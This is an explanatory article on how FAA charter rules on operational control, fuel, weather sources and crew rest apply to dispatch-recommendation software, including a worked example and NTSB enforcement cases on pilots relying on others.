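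The FAA's 2018 A008 template requires the company to make its pilots aware that they may face enforcement if they fail to follow the company's directions. This clause makes more sense as a warning against taking orders from aircraft owners or flying trips the company hasn't approved than as a power to order a reluctant captain to fly. The same template requires the pilot to determine whether the flight can go safely, which would be pointless if the company could dictate the answer. A manager's instruction also can't override section 91.3, which is a federal regulation.

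Requiring a second approval can catch more errors, but only if the two people judge separately. If the manager and the captain each miss one unsafe flight in ten, and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only one in a hundred. If both rely on the same program's score, they will tend to miss the same flights, and the rate could be close to one in ten again. A second approval also stops more safe flights. If each person wrongly stops one safe flight in twenty, independently, together they will stop nearly one in ten.

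For helicopter air ambulances, the pilot's part in assessing risk is mandatory. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 135.619 Operations control centers* (2025) and the section before it, the PIC must complete a risk worksheet before the first leg, sign it, and record the date and time. The company must keep the worksheet for at least 90 days. Companies with ten or more of these helicopters must also have an operations control centre. Software could fill in much of the worksheet, but the PIC would still have to sign it.

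### The company wants to go and the pilot refuses

Suppose a charter jet is due to leave for a mountain airport at dusk. The software rates the trip as low risk, and the director of operations approves it. The captain then phones a pilot who has just landed there, learns that the runway is covered in slush, and refuses to go.

The flight can't leave with that captain, whatever the program's score and even if the director approves, because the score and the approval together count as only one of the required sign-offs. The FAA's voluntary circular on air tours goes further, advising ground staff not to suggest or direct otherwise if the pilot believes that a flight shouldn't start or continue because of weather or another safety factor. It also advises them not to offer the opinion that a flight can go when weather is a factor.

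If a captain refuses a flight, the company may want to use another captain, and § 135.109 lets it designate one. This is sometimes proper, such as when a rested captain replaces one who refused because of tiredness. But if the first captain refused because of slush on the runway, the second faces the same hazard. The company also knows about the slush from the first captain's report, so § 135.69 requires it to restrict or suspend operations if the slush makes them hazardous. It should also tell the second captain why the first refused, as part of the available information about the flight.

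If a captain declines a trip and the scheduling software automatically offers it to the next captain, and then the next, the company will end up with whichever pilot is most willing to go. The software should instead hold the trip, prompt the captain for a reason and refer the refusal to a manager. These rules let a captain refuse, but employment and whistleblower law govern what the company may do to the captain afterwards.

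### The software objects and the pilot wants to fly

In the opposite case, the program recommends no-go, but the captain sees a clear sky and wants to leave. The right response depends on the reason for the recommendation.

The software may have found a legal limit, such as the captain having run out of permitted duty time or the destination's weather being below the required minimum. The captain's final authority doesn't override these limits or those in the company's OpSpecs. Only an emergency would allow a deviation, and a customer's urgent meeting doesn't qualify.

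The objection may instead come from a company policy, such as a maximum risk score. The captain can't waive the policy alone, because it is a condition of the company's approval. A manager with the necessary authority may be able to, if the manual allows it. The air-tour circular suggests a sensible procedure in which ground specialists approve only low-risk flights and refer anything higher to someone such as the director of operations or chief pilot. If nobody at that level approves, the flight doesn't go. The specialist can also direct the pilot to decline a flight if the remaining risk seems too great, even if the pilot has proposed a way to reduce it.

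If the program's output is only advice, the captain and the manager may disagree with it and go, but they should still find out why it recommended against the flight. The program may have used an old forecast, in which case someone can correct the input and run it again. But it may have flagged a crosswind that will reach the destination two hours after the captain checked the sky at the departure airport. Once they understand that hazard, they know about it for the purposes of § 135.69, even if the sky there was clear.

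A captain who takes off after an authorised manager has refused the flight is in a much worse position. The company hasn't authorised the flight, and the captain has disobeyed the kind of direction that the A008 template warns pilots about. It is less clear where the captain stands if the software returned a no-go result and nobody at the company adopted it. The manual should settle that case in advance.

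### The software proposes a diversion

Now suppose the jet is an hour from its destination when the program predicts thunderstorms there and proposes landing at another airport. It sends the proposal to the captain's tablet and to the company's operations desk.

The captain decides what the aircraft does. A manager with operational control may direct a diversion, because that control extends to conducting and terminating flights. Under the air-tour circular, ground specialists are expected to do so if the risk becomes unacceptable. According to the circular, specialists at some operators first advise the pilot of a hazard, then suggest a way to deal with it, and direct a change only if necessary. But if the captain knows that the proposed airport is worse, perhaps because there is ice in the cloud on the way, the captain's final authority prevails.

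A captain who declines the diversion may still be barred from continuing as planned. Under § 135.69, a PIC who knows of a hazard at the destination may not continue towards it unless, in the PIC's opinion, the hazard should be gone by arrival or there is no safer procedure. If there is no safer procedure, continuing counts as an emergency. Only the PIC's opinion matters under this rule, whereas the airline rule for domestic and flag flights, in Casemine's *14 CFR 121.627* (2016), also includes the dispatcher's. A charter captain therefore has to judge whether the storm will have passed, and can't dismiss the thunderstorm warning just because it came from a program.

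A ranking program could suggest a different airport for business reasons unrelated to safety, such as having the aircraft in place for the company's next customer. A person with operational control should approve this request before it reaches the crew as anything more than an idea. The captain may agree if the change is safe and lawful.

Section 135.100 forbids the company to require, and pilots to perform, duties unrelated to the aircraft's safe operation during critical phases of flight. These are taxi, takeoff, landing, and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. During these phases, the company should hold a message about the next customer but send one about a closed runway, keeping it short enough to read without distracting the crew from flying.

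### When one pilot holds both keys

In a single-pilot company, no second person approves the pilot's decision to fly. According to the FAA, the company must still designate who is responsible for operational control, and the A008 template makes the listed pilot accountable for the safety of its flights. There may soon be more of these companies. The FAA's *N 8900.746*, a July 2025 notice, describes the agency's work to shorten the wait for new applicants with simple operations.

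Here the software may be the only second opinion before a flight, but the pilot can dismiss a no-go recommendation with one tap, and nobody else has to agree. The opinion also isn't fully independent of the pilot. If the program asks how well the pilot slept, the answer comes from someone who may want to make the trip.

A single pilot can give the software's scores more weight by setting limits in advance. The pilot might decide in a quiet week that any score above 20 requires calling an experienced colleague before departure. The colleague would have no authority over the flight, but a bad score is harder to explain away to another pilot than to oneself.

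An aircraft carrying passengers under IFR normally needs a second in command, but § 135.105 lets an approved autopilot replace that pilot on some smaller aircraft. The operator must satisfy the FAA that this is safe and have the authorisation added to its OpSpecs. Once a year, the pilot must also show competent instrument flying and radio work with and without the autopilot. These rules contain no similar test for dispatch software. A single-pilot operator could apply the same idea by occasionally planning a trip by hand before looking at the software's recommendation.

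In some places the pilot has to assess the weather without published reports. The exception for isolated areas lets certain pilots without an instrument rating fly small single-engine airplanes by day in good weather, generally within 250 nautical miles of base. If no weather reports or forecasts are available, the PIC may rely on personal observations or those of another competent observer. A program that depends on published weather has little to offer in that situation.

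## When a recommendation becomes a decision

Before a charter flight, a manager must make a finding about the crew and aircraft, and a pilot must make one about the flight. Software can now work out both answers and present them for approval. The A008 template requires each person to "determine and have sufficient knowledge of" the facts, which provides a test for who made the decision. A person authorised by the company has made it if they knew enough to make the required finding and did so themselves, rather than only passing on the software's answer.

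If a program releases a trip while the manager is asleep, the manager hasn't determined anything, even if they know everything about the trip. A manager who taps "approve" without knowing when the pilots last slept has made a determination of sorts, but without sufficient knowledge.

The FAA doesn't define "sufficient" in the template. It can't mean first-hand knowledge, since no director of operations personally inspects the engines and observes the pilots' rest before each trip. The FAA's 2012 draft guidance for inspectors lets a crew scheduling department check rest and qualifications, as long as people with operational control can verify that it did. A reasonable reading is that the person must know the facts behind the finding and where they came from, and be free to reach the opposite conclusion. Under this reading, the finding is the director's own if, without the recommendation on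 the screen, the director could still explain why these two pilots may fly this trip.

Managers already accept a mechanic's signature in the maintenance log, which comes with a record of what the mechanic did about a particular defect. A green tick labelled "crew legal" is less specific. It could mean that the program checked the pilots' rest, flight time and medical certificates, or only one of these. If the screen also shows which rules the program applied and which numbers it used, the manager can rely on the tick about as much as on the log. Operators therefore need not avoid such software, but it should display these details.

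The company's manual should state whose approval turns a recommendation into a decision. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operating Requirements*, the manual must set out the duties, responsibilities and authority of the managers who act for the company. An inspector can then compare the name in the software's log with the name in the manual.

### What the FAA has written

The FAA doesn't appear to have made or proposed a rule on recommendation software under Part 135. FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), last updated on September 15, lists no proposed or final rule with such software in its title. The closest match is a May proposal, *Prohibition of Remote Dispatching*, but Part 135 doesn't require dispatchers. A broader document could still cover the subject, and the list leaves out inspector guidance. A company that wants to automate any part of its releases should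 ask its principal operations inspector.

The FAA has addressed an older and simpler kind of program, which computes flight plans. Its draft guidance warns that "Use of a computed flight plan does not guarantee accuracy". Inspectors must check that the company requires flight crews, dispatchers and other operational control staff to verify their flight plans. The manual must also give them adequate procedures to "scrutinize" every plan, whether a computer or a person produced it. The draft calls it desirable for programs to check for their own errors, but notes that these programs still go wrong if someone enters bad data. Its wording is more than a decade old, and anyone quoting it should check the inspectors' handbook for the current version.

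The same draft requires a way to substantiate fuel estimates. This can be as simple as comparing the predicted arrival fuel with the fuel actually left, which a crew can do on every flight. Most recommendations can't be checked this way, because nobody finds out how the rejected plans would have turned out. A program that ranks recovery plans surely needs at least as much scrutiny as a plain fuel calculation.

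### Five degrees of automation

The least automated tools only show data, such as the forecast, the fuel burn or the time each pilot went off duty. The manager and the captain make the findings themselves, so the company passes the test easily, provided the data are right and someone reads them. The screen layout can still influence those findings. For example, a captain is more likely to miss a short runway if its length is three taps away.

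A program that checks flight-time limits does part of the reasoning behind a dispatch decision. For unscheduled flights with one or two pilots, eCFR's *Crewmember Flight Time and Duty Period Limitations and Rest Requirements* caps each pilot's flight time at 500 hours in a calendar quarter, 800 in two consecutive quarters and 1,400 in a calendar year. These caps cover all of a pilot's commercial flying, including trips for other employers that may be missing from the company's program. A pass therefore means only that the pilot is within the limits according to the company's records. The manager can base a sound finding on it only after the pilot has reported any outside flying.

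When software ranks plans, the top plan is only the one that scored better than the others. All of them could be unsafe, or the top plan could break a rule that the program doesn't check. A manager who picks the top plan because of its rank hasn't made a finding on any of them. To pass the test, the manager has to check the crew and aircraft in the chosen plan, as they would if a colleague had suggested it.

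Other programs put a plan into effect unless someone objects within, say, ten minutes. A008 requires the manager's finding before the flight, and a lack of objection doesn't show that anyone made it, because the manager may not have looked at the plan. A company that uses data displays, limit checks or rankings fails to meet this requirement only when its people are careless, but one that uses this kind of default can fail even when everyone follows the procedure. Keeping the trip on hold until a named person approves it fixes the problem, though some trips will then leave late because a manager was slow to answer.

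With automatic release, the program sends the crew on their way as soon as its own conditions are met. One human finding survives, because the captain still has to determine that the flight can go. The manager's finding is missing, and the template doesn't let a pilot assigned to the flight supply it. (The template makes separate provision for companies with a single pilot in command.)

A lawful arrangement can look much the same from the cockpit. Since one finding can cover a series of flights, a manager might check a crew and an aircraft in the morning for four legs and let the program send the paperwork for each. The program then transmits a decision that a person has already made. But if the second leg runs late or a pilot reports a defect, the manager's finding may no longer fit the next flight. The program should then stop and prompt the manager for a new one.

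### Close cases

Showing only one plan, with one aircraft, one crew and one alternate airport, can satisfy A008, because the manager has to find the crew and aircraft acceptable and doesn't need another plan to do so. The captain needs more information, because § 91.103 requires the captain to know the alternatives if the flight can't go as planned.

The draft guidance shows how quickly an alternate can become unusable. At Bozeman, Montana, a switch from easterly to strong westerly winds raised the ceiling (the height of the lowest cloud layer covering most of the sky) required to use the airport as an alternate from 600 to 1,200 feet, and the required visibility from 1½ to 3½ miles. A captain who had seen only Bozeman on the screen would have to find another airport, perhaps in flight.

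Filtering is harder to notice. A program may consider 40 plans and show three. Removing unlawful plans is useful if the program has the rules right, but removing expensive ones is a business judgment. If the vendor set the cost limit, perhaps nobody at the charter company knows it exists.

The A008 findings don't require a comparison, so the company can still comply with the template. But if the program has dropped the option of waiting two hours for fog to lift, the manager can choose only among three ways of flying into it, and has lost the most important choice before seeing the screen. The screen should always show delay and cancellation as options, and list what the program left out and why.

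A very fast approval can look careless even when it follows careful work. A log might show that the director of operations approved a trip four seconds after the plan appeared, but the director may have already spent an hour that afternoon arranging the crew and checking the aircraft, and the approval may only have recorded the result.

A long run of such approvals is harder to explain. Someone who approves 40 trips in three minutes has four and a half seconds per trip to make findings on the crew and the aircraft. Unless they knew the facts beforehand, they have relayed the software's findings. Spending a minute on each trip wouldn't prove that they checked anything. How well people check is a question for experiments.

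The last close case is a message that goes straight from the vendor's program to the pilot. The FAA's warning to pilots about contrary instructions from outsiders exempts safety-of-flight information, but the template doesn't define that term or mention software. How to treat the message therefore depends on what it says and whether the company adopted it.

The captain may use safety information, such as "Runway 16 closed until 19:00", no matter who sent it. A message such as "Depart at 18:45 on the northern route" is an instruction. If a named manager approved it, it is the company's instruction and the vendor only relayed it. If nobody at the company approved it and it conflicts with the manager's plan, a captain who follows it does what the template warns against.

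Some messages contain both safety information and a recommendation, such as a report of severe turbulence ahead with advice to descend. The captain should treat the turbulence report as information and decide separately whether to ask air traffic control for a lower altitude. A bare "low risk, go" is hard to defend as safety information because it gives the pilot a conclusion without the facts behind it.

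A company that tried to avoid the problem by telling its pilots to follow whatever the app displays would still fail the test. The vendor's messages would then arguably be the company's own directions, but the company would have adopted them without anyone looking at them.

### A flight with too little fuel

A hypothetical flight shows how these rules work together. A charter jet with two pilots is scheduled to fly its last trip of the day under instrument flight rules, leaving at 18:00 and landing at 20:00. The crew is due to finish work at 20:30. The trip to the destination takes 2,400 pounds of fuel. Flying on to the nearest suitable alternate would take another 600, and flying for 45 minutes at normal cruising speed takes 900.

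The software proposes 3,700 pounds of fuel and no alternate. It relies on the vendor's forecast, which predicts a ceiling of 2,500 feet and visibility of 5 miles at the destination. The National Weather Service forecast predicts 1,200 feet and 3 miles.

Under § 135.223 (eCFR, as of July 2026), an airplane in instrument conditions must carry enough fuel to reach its destination, fly on to an alternate, and then fly for another 45 minutes. The company may leave out the fuel for the alternate if the destination has a standard instrument approach and the forecast is good enough for at least an hour before and an hour after the estimated arrival.

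The required ceiling depends on the airport. In a circling approach, the pilot flies towards the airport on instruments and then manoeuvres by eye to line up with a runway. The minimum descent altitude (MDA) is the lowest altitude the pilot may descend to before seeing the runway environment. If the airport authorises circling, the forecast ceiling must be at least 1,500 feet above the lowest circling MDA. If circling isn't authorised, the program has to calculate two heights, 2,000 feet above the airport and 1,500 feet above the lowest published minimum, and the forecast ceiling must reach the higher one. The visibility must be at least 3 miles, or 2 miles more than the lowest minimum for the approach, whichever is greater.

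Suppose this airport's lowest circling MDA is 600 feet above the airport, and the approach requires 1 mile of visibility. The flight can go without an alternate only if the forecast ceiling is at least 600 + 1,500 = 2,100 feet and the visibility at least 3 miles. (Charts give the MDA above sea level and forecasts give the ceiling above the ground, so the program has to convert one of them.)

| | Vendor's forecast | Weather Service forecast |
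|---|---|---|
| Ceiling and visibility | 2,500 feet, 5 miles | 1,200 feet, 3 miles |
| Alternate needed? | No | Yes, because the ceiling is below 2,100 feet |
| Fuel to destination | 2,400 lb | 2,400 lb |
| Fuel to alternate | None | 600 lb |
| 45-minute reserve | 900 lb | 900 lb |
| Legal minimum | 3,300 lb | 3,900 lb |
| Software's 3,700 lb | 400 lb over | 200 lb short |

The weather is still good enough to go. Section 135.219 bars an instrument departure unless the latest reports or forecasts put the destination at or above its landing minimums at the estimated time of arrival. The destination's 1,200 feet and 3 miles are well above its minimums of 600 feet and 1 mile. Section 135.221 also requires the alternate to be forecast at or above its own minimums at the estimated time of arrival there. If it is, the flight can lawfully leave with 3,900 pounds of fuel at takeoff, plus taxi fuel.

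The 200-pound shortage is modest, equal to ten minutes of flying at 1,200 pounds an hour. If the jet couldn't land at its destination and went to the alternate, it would arrive with 35 minutes of fuel instead of 45. The error is hard to spot because the plan looks cautious. A captain who sees 400 pounds above the legal minimum may not ask how the program calculated that minimum.

### Whose forecast counts

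Under § 135.213, anyone whom Part 135 requires to use a weather report or forecast must use one from the National Weather Service or from a source that the service or the FAA has approved. Without such approval, a vendor's forecast can't remove the need for an alternate, even if it might be better than the approved one.

The FAA's *Approved Sources of Aviation Weather Reports and Forecasts*, another inspector draft from about 2012, divides weather products into two groups. Companies must use primary products for all operational decisions. Supplementary products, such as experimental forecasting tools, may help a pilot understand the weather but don't satisfy the regulations. So the captain could have carried more fuel if the vendor's forecast had been worse than the official one, but can't carry less than the official forecast requires because the vendor's is better.

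A charter company can seek approval for its own weather sources. One route is an Enhanced Weather Information System (EWINS), in which trained meteorologists or aircraft dispatchers prepare forecasts from approved reports. A forecast that a program generates without them doesn't fit this description. For other sources, the draft requires the inspector to get permission from FAA headquarters and show that the source is at least as safe. The application must include the company's training on using the product.

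A captain can check whether a vendor's forecast is approved by looking in the company's OpSpec A010, where any approval should appear. The template in FAA's *OpSpec A010 Nonmandatory Revision and Associated Order 8900.1 Guidance* (2020) has spaces for the name of an EWINS source, the manual that describes it and the date of approval. The same notice lets companies in Alaska and Hawaii fly an instrument approach to some airports that have no official weather report, using sources such as weather cameras together with an area forecast. The company must list each airport and the approved technique, and name an alternate that has a weather report.

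The rule on sources may change, though the change probably wouldn't help this flight. In May 2026 the FAA proposed to replace weather reports from the National Weather Service with reports from the FAA and other sources it approves, because the service no longer provides the reports the regulations describe. Those reports cover current conditions, and the FAA's *Flexibility Enhancements of Weather Reporting Systems* (2026) would still require forecasts to come from the weather service or an FAA-approved source. The FAA had listed no final rule by mid-September.

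The proposal does show that the FAA will accept computer-estimated weather. It cites a safety panel that met in 2024 to consider using computed weather where sensor readings are missing. The panel rated the risk as low, provided the FAA required adjustments for factors such as the age and variability of the data. AIN's *FAA Revises Real-time Weather Analysis Guidance Following Operator Feedback* (2026) reports that the FAA already lets operators use real-time mesoscale analysis, a weather service product, when an airport's sensors fail to report temperature or altimeter settings. In both cases, the FAA or its panel examined the use and attached conditions, whereas the vendor in the example has only displayed a forecast.

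### Who should catch the fuel error

The captain has the clearest duty to catch the error, because both the pilot's finding under A008 and the preflight duty in § 91.103 cover the fuel requirements. The check takes a few minutes: the captain sees that the plan has no alternate, opens the official forecast, compares 1,200 feet with 2,100 feet, and adds 600 pounds to the 3,300-pound minimum.

Whoever prepares the company's flight plan should have caught the fuel error earlier. In draft guidance, the FAA tells inspectors to make sure that a Part 135 company's manual has procedures for meeting the fuel rule in § 135.223. But at some small companies, nobody checks the program's fuel figure before it reaches the captain. The manager who approves the crew and aircraft may never see the forecast, and can correctly approve both even when the fuel is wrong.

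A captain who corrects the fuel error by simply adding 200 pounds may make the jet too heavy. If the jet was only 100 pounds below its maximum takeoff weight, the added fuel puts it 100 pounds over. The guidance requires companies to have a way to limit the load when weather requires more fuel, which here might mean leaving some baggage behind. If the jet has more than one engine, the company also has to correct the load manifest.

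### A delay of 45 minutes

The passengers then call to say they are running late. The software moves the departure to 18:45 and the crew's planned completion from 20:30 to 21:15. It displays "Rest: 12 hours" with a green tick. The arrival is now 20:45, so the forecast has to be checked again for the period from 19:45 to 21:45.

Both pilots did have 12 hours off duty, from 19:00 the evening before until they reported for work at 07:00. But § 135.267(d), in the eCFR's text as of August 2026, requires at least 10 consecutive hours of rest within the 24 hours before the assignment's planned completion. For a 20:30 finish, those 24 hours begin at 20:30 the previous evening and include 10.5 hours of rest. For the delayed finish at 21:15, they begin at 21:15 and include only 9.75 hours, even though the pilots' actual rest has not changed.

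The software could have made this mistake by measuring the rest before the crew reported without rechecking it against the new finishing time, or by applying the wrong rule. Under § 135.265, which covers scheduled passenger flights, pilots with less than 8 hours of scheduled flight time need only 9 hours of rest in the 24 hours before a flight segment ends. A program set up for a commuter airline would pass this crew with 45 minutes to spare.

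If a crew has no long break during the day, ten hours of rest out of 24 leaves 14 hours for duty, so pilots who report at 07:00 must plan to finish by 21:00. The company can accept a delay of 30 minutes but not 45.

The exceptions don't help either. Section 135.263(d) excuses some delays beyond the company's or crew's control, such as bad weather, but its wording addresses flight time limits and doesn't mention rest. Section 135.267(c) offers a different arrangement for crews with a regularly assigned duty period, but that period can't exceed 14 hours, and this one would last 14 hours and 15 minutes. Because the rest rule refers to the *planned* completion time, a delay that everyone knows about while the jet is still parked is different from a headwind that delays an honestly planned flight after takeoff.

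The company and the pilots both have to catch this error. Under § 135.263(a), a company may assign a flight, and a pilot may accept it, only if the assignment meets the flight-time and rest rules. The scheduler should be the first to see the new finishing time, and can count back 24 hours from it or add 14 hours to the reporting time. Each pilot should do the same check before accepting the delay. The pilots also know things the scheduler may not, such as whether a call from the company interrupted the previous night's rest.

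The manager must also decide whether the crew is eligible for a trip ending at 21:15, because that afternoon's finding covered only a trip ending at 20:30. If the software's change takes effect on its own, the company has moved from a limit check to automatic release, perhaps without noticing. The program should instead cancel the earlier approval whenever the planned completion time changes and prompt the manager for a new one.

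The company should also record who agreed to the change. For airlines, the FAA's draft guidance recommends that an amendment to a flight's release include the reason, the conditions, the time it takes effect, and the names of the person who authorised it and the person who agreed to it, such as the captain. The guidance doesn't extend this to Part 135, but a charter company could easily adopt it. Unlike a new time on a tablet, an entry with a reason and two names would show that people had considered the delay.

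The manager can ask the passengers to be ready for an 18:30 departure, find another crew or postpone the trip until the next day. Software can help a great deal in finding another crew by listing every rested pilot within reach. Contacting them requires care, because § 135.263(b) forbids the company to assign a pilot any duty during a required rest period. If pilots are expected to answer the program's messages at 2 a.m., that period may no longer count as required rest.

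If nobody catches either error, the flight will probably end well. The jet will land at about 20:45 with roughly 1,300 pounds of fuel, as the software predicted. The crew will go home at 21:15, 15 minutes later than the rest rule allowed them to plan for. Someone may then compare the planned and actual fuel on arrival, as the guidance suggests, and find that they match. This comparison checks the program's estimate of fuel burn, but it doesn't check whether the flight should have carried fuel for an alternate, which it should have.

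## Reliance on wrong software output: enforcement and liability

An FAA inspector reviewing that flight's records would find two broken rules, one on fuel and one on rest. Both errors began in the software, but the FAA can act against the charter company, the pilots or both because they hold certificates it can suspend and the software does not. The vendor is more likely to face a lawsuit than FAA action, and probably only if there is an accident.

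### Action against the company and the pilot

The FAA can fine a charter company (a "civil penalty") or suspend or revoke its certificate. Some fines are small. According to Shackelford, the FAA ordered Helicopter Flite, a Part 135 carrier, to pay $11,000 for not having exclusive use of the only aircraft it was authorised to operate. The head of the FAA then reversed the penalty because the agency hadn't proved its case, but the FAA's *In the Matter of Helicopter Flite, Inc* (2011) later modified that ruling partly in the agency's favour.

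Losing the certificate is much worse. In May 2008 the FAA issued an emergency order suspending the certificate of Air Trek, a Florida air ambulance company, and later sought to revoke it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also hears appeals in these cases, ruled against the FAA in April 2009 (AviationPros, *NTSB Finds FAA's Revocation of Air Ambulance Operating Certificate "Short on Proof"*, 2009). By then the company had been grounded for 11 months.

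The FAA commonly penalizes a pilot by suspending their certificate for a set number of days. The pilot can appeal to an NTSB law judge, then to the full Board and then to a federal court. The FAA can also pursue the pilot and the company together, as it did with a pilot and a charter company in the NTSB case *Babbitt v. Wallace* (2009). It could do the same for the rest error in the example, because § 135.263(a) binds both the company and the pilot.

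The FAA often adds a charge under § 91.13(a), which prohibits operating an aircraft in a "careless or reckless manner" that endangers someone else's life or property. In cases against pilots, the Board has long held that proof of an operational violation also proves this charge. If the FAA showed that the captain took off without the required fuel, it wouldn't need separate evidence of carelessness. The FAA could arguably bring the same charge against the company or the manager who approved the flight, because the definition of "operate" includes authorising an aircraft's use.

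Flying the wrong aircraft can also lead to enforcement action. In one case before the NTSB, the FAA charged a pilot under § 91.13(a), among other rules, for carrying passengers on behalf of Interstate Helicopters in a helicopter not listed in the company's OpSpecs. Recovery software that swapped in an unlisted aircraft could expose a captain to the same charge. The Board does make some allowance for pilots who don't know the business side of a flight. According to Alan Armstrong Law's *The Defense of an Airman in Allegations of Illegal 135 Operation*, the Board declined in Administrator v. Fulop (1988) to hold a pilot strictly liable for illegal air taxi flights whose economics the pilot may not have understood.

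### Two computers and one fuel load

NTSB's *Sturgell v. Glennon and Shewbart* (2008) concerns an airline flight on which two computers gave opposite results on whether the plane had enough fuel. In November 2004, a Delta shuttle was waiting to leave Washington for New York when controllers offered the crew a route 97 nautical miles longer than planned. The captain, John Glennon, entered the route into the cockpit computer, concluded that 10,500 pounds of fuel was enough, and took off. The dispatcher entered the same route into a planning computer, which showed too little fuel, and about a minute after takeoff sent a message telling the crew to refuse the route.

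Controllers later shortened the route. Near New York, a controller turned the aircraft away from the airport, and Glennon declared a fuel emergency to get priority. The aircraft landed with at least 5,300 pounds of fuel.

The FAA suspended Glennon for 120 days and the first officer for 45. A law judge reduced the suspensions to 60 and 10 days, and the Board then overturned them. The airline rule required enough fuel to reach New York and fly for another 45 minutes. Delta's original plan allowed 3,970 pounds for the trip after takeoff and 4,000 for the 45 minutes. The highest estimate of the extra fuel for the longer route was 1,600 pounds, for a total of 9,570, which was 930 less than the aircraft had. The planning computer showed a shortage because Delta's policy had added 2,200 pounds for expected delays, and the FAA couldn't prove that the regulation required all of it.

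A software warning doesn't prove that the pilot broke a rule, because the program may apply a stricter standard than the law does. This is somewhat reassuring for charter companies that set their software's limits above the legal minimum. It doesn't help the captain in the worked example, whose 3,700 pounds of fuel is 200 pounds less than § 135.223 requires.

Landing safely with 1,300 pounds wouldn't help that captain much either. Glennon also argued that the aircraft had landed with more than enough fuel, but the Board found the point "not particularly useful" because the rule concerned the fuel on board at takeoff.

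### The reasonable reliance defence

A pilot who has broken a rule can argue that the mistake was someone else's and that it was reasonable to trust that person. The NTSB summarised the test for this defence in *Administrator v. Fay and Takacs* (1992) and quoted it in *Hinson v. Morrison* (1994). The captain is generally responsible for the whole flight, but if the task was another person's responsibility, the captain had no independent obligation or ability to find out the information, and the captain had no reason to question the other person's performance, "then and only then will no violation be found".

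The Board has kept the defence narrow. It may apply where the work requires "specialized, technical expertise" that a crew member couldn't be expected to have. The FAA has to prove the violation, but the burden of proving the defence is on the pilot.

In Morrison, controllers cleared an Eastern Airlines flight into Atlanta to descend to 12,000 feet. The first officer read this back correctly but set 10,000 in the altitude selector, and the aircraft descended to 10,600. The captain, who hadn't heard the clearance, said he had twice asked the first officer about the altitude because 10,000 feet was unusual for an arrival there. The Board counted these questions against him as an admission of doubt, and held that a prudent pilot in his position would have called the controllers, even with "10,000" showing in the selector.

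In the NTSB case *Blakey v. Jolly* (2007), a captain gave his co-pilot "total responsibility" for navigation near the restricted airspace around Washington. The co-pilot had more experience dealing with controllers, and the two had flown together before. The captain knew they needed clearance to enter the airspace but never checked that they had it. They entered without it, and his certificate was suspended for 30 days.

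In a more recent case, *Hardwick v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Higginbotham, 2026), a federal appeals court upheld a 150-day suspension of Glen Hardwick, who had flown a jet whose tail number had been altered with tape and didn't match its current registration. The owner told him that the number had reverted to an earlier one, and Hardwick testified that the FAA's online database showed the same thing. The court held that he had a duty to verify the registration himself and had ignored obvious warnings, including a written notice from FAA inspectors before the return flight.

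The Board didn't believe Hardwick's account of the database, because an inspector testified that it showed the other number. The case therefore doesn't settle what happens to a pilot who carefully checks an official database that contains a wrong entry.

### Whether a program counts as "another"

Several decisions limit the defence to reliance on crew members. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Wayne C. Nutsch v. National Transportation Safety Board*, the duty must be assigned to the co-pilot or another crew member. *Curtis Kekoa, Jr. v. National Transportation Safety Board* also describes the defence as reliance on other crew members. Shackelford's *Experimental Helicopter Purchaser Receives Suspension for Registration and Airworthiness Violations* reports that the NTSB rejected a buyer's reliance on a helicopter's previous owner, who was not a crew member.

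Dispatch software and the vendor's support desk fail this version of the test. The charter company's own scheduler also fails it, unless the scheduler is a member of the crew.

This limit isn't entirely firm, though. In Hardwick, the court considered whether the pilot had reasonably trusted the aircraft's owner, and didn't reject the argument simply because the owner wasn't crew. The test it quoted refers only to "the responsibility of another". A future pilot might persuade the Board that "another" includes a company's maintenance manager or dispatcher. Extending the word to a program would be much harder, because a program has no responsibilities of its own. A pilot's lawyer would do better to argue that the pilot trusted the person who ran the program and passed on its result.

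No NTSB or court decision appears to have applied the defence to software that recommends dispatch decisions, so this is an inference from cases about people. The nearest decisions on faulty data support this inference. *Pilot's Reliance Upon VFR GPS Does Not Excuse TFR Bust* (Reigel, 2012) reports that the NTSB refused to excuse a pilot who entered temporarily restricted airspace while relying on a malfunctioning GPS.

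Pilots have defended themselves more successfully when the official source was at fault. Shackelford's *FSS Briefers Failure to Provide NOTAM Info to Pilot Results in Dismissal* describes Administrator v. Dress, in which a pilot flew into the prohibited area around Camp David soon after September 11, 2001. The government had expanded the area's radius from 3 miles to 8, and the official briefing allegedly omitted the change. The Board said it wouldn't punish a pilot for missing a restriction that was absent from the briefing and unavailable from other sources. A captain who missed the official forecast because a vendor's app didn't show it couldn't use this argument, since the forecast was available elsewhere.

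### What the pilot could have checked

Even if the Board did let a program count as "another", most software errors would fail the rest of the test.

| Software error | The pilot's duty or ability to check | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The fuel figure leaves out the alternate | The pilot must know the fuel requirements and can open the official forecast | The defence fails |
| The rest display is wrong after a delay | The pilot may not accept an unlawful assignment and knows their own hours | The defence fails |
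| The maintenance record shows an inspection that nobody did | The pilot must determine that inspections were done, but usually has to rely on the records | The best chance, if the pilot followed the manual's procedure and saw nothing wrong |
| The assigned aircraft isn't on the OpSpecs | The company must keep the pilot informed, but the pilot can ask to see the list | Uncertain |

Being unable to recompute a risk score isn't enough to meet the test, which requires that the captain have neither the obligation nor the "ability to ascertain the information". If the software learns from past trips and nobody has explained how it calculated the score, a captain might argue that the ability was missing. But the captain's duty concerns the weather, the runway and the fuel, which the captain can still check.

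The program's good track record probably wouldn't help the captain much either. Jolly's co-pilot was the more experienced of the two, and the Board still expected Jolly to ask. By the same reasoning, a captain who had seen the program get 1,000 trips right would still have to look at the fuel requirement for the next one.

A captain could have reason to doubt a program if, for example, its forecast differed from the official one or the vendor had warned customers about a fault. An on-screen notice to verify everything against official sources would also hurt the captain's case, though the vendor may have put it there to protect itself.

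*Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Wiener, 2016) concerned Richard Boeta, a pilot who flew a jet for two companies. One of them, the charter company USAC Airways, issued computer-generated dispatch sheets for its flights. In May 2011 USAC asked the FAA to remove the jet from its OpSpecs, which ended its permission to fly the jet in airspace where controllers halve the usual vertical separation between aircraft. Nobody told Boeta, who flew the jet there that September. His reliance defence failed partly because the USAC dispatch sheets had stopped coming, which gave him reason to question whether the permission still applied.

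These cases all concern pilots and don't give a charter company a similar defence, because the company is responsible to the FAA for its staff and the data it buys. A company that relied on a reputable vendor might get a smaller penalty, but it would be unwise to expect more leniency than that.

### Reporting the mistake

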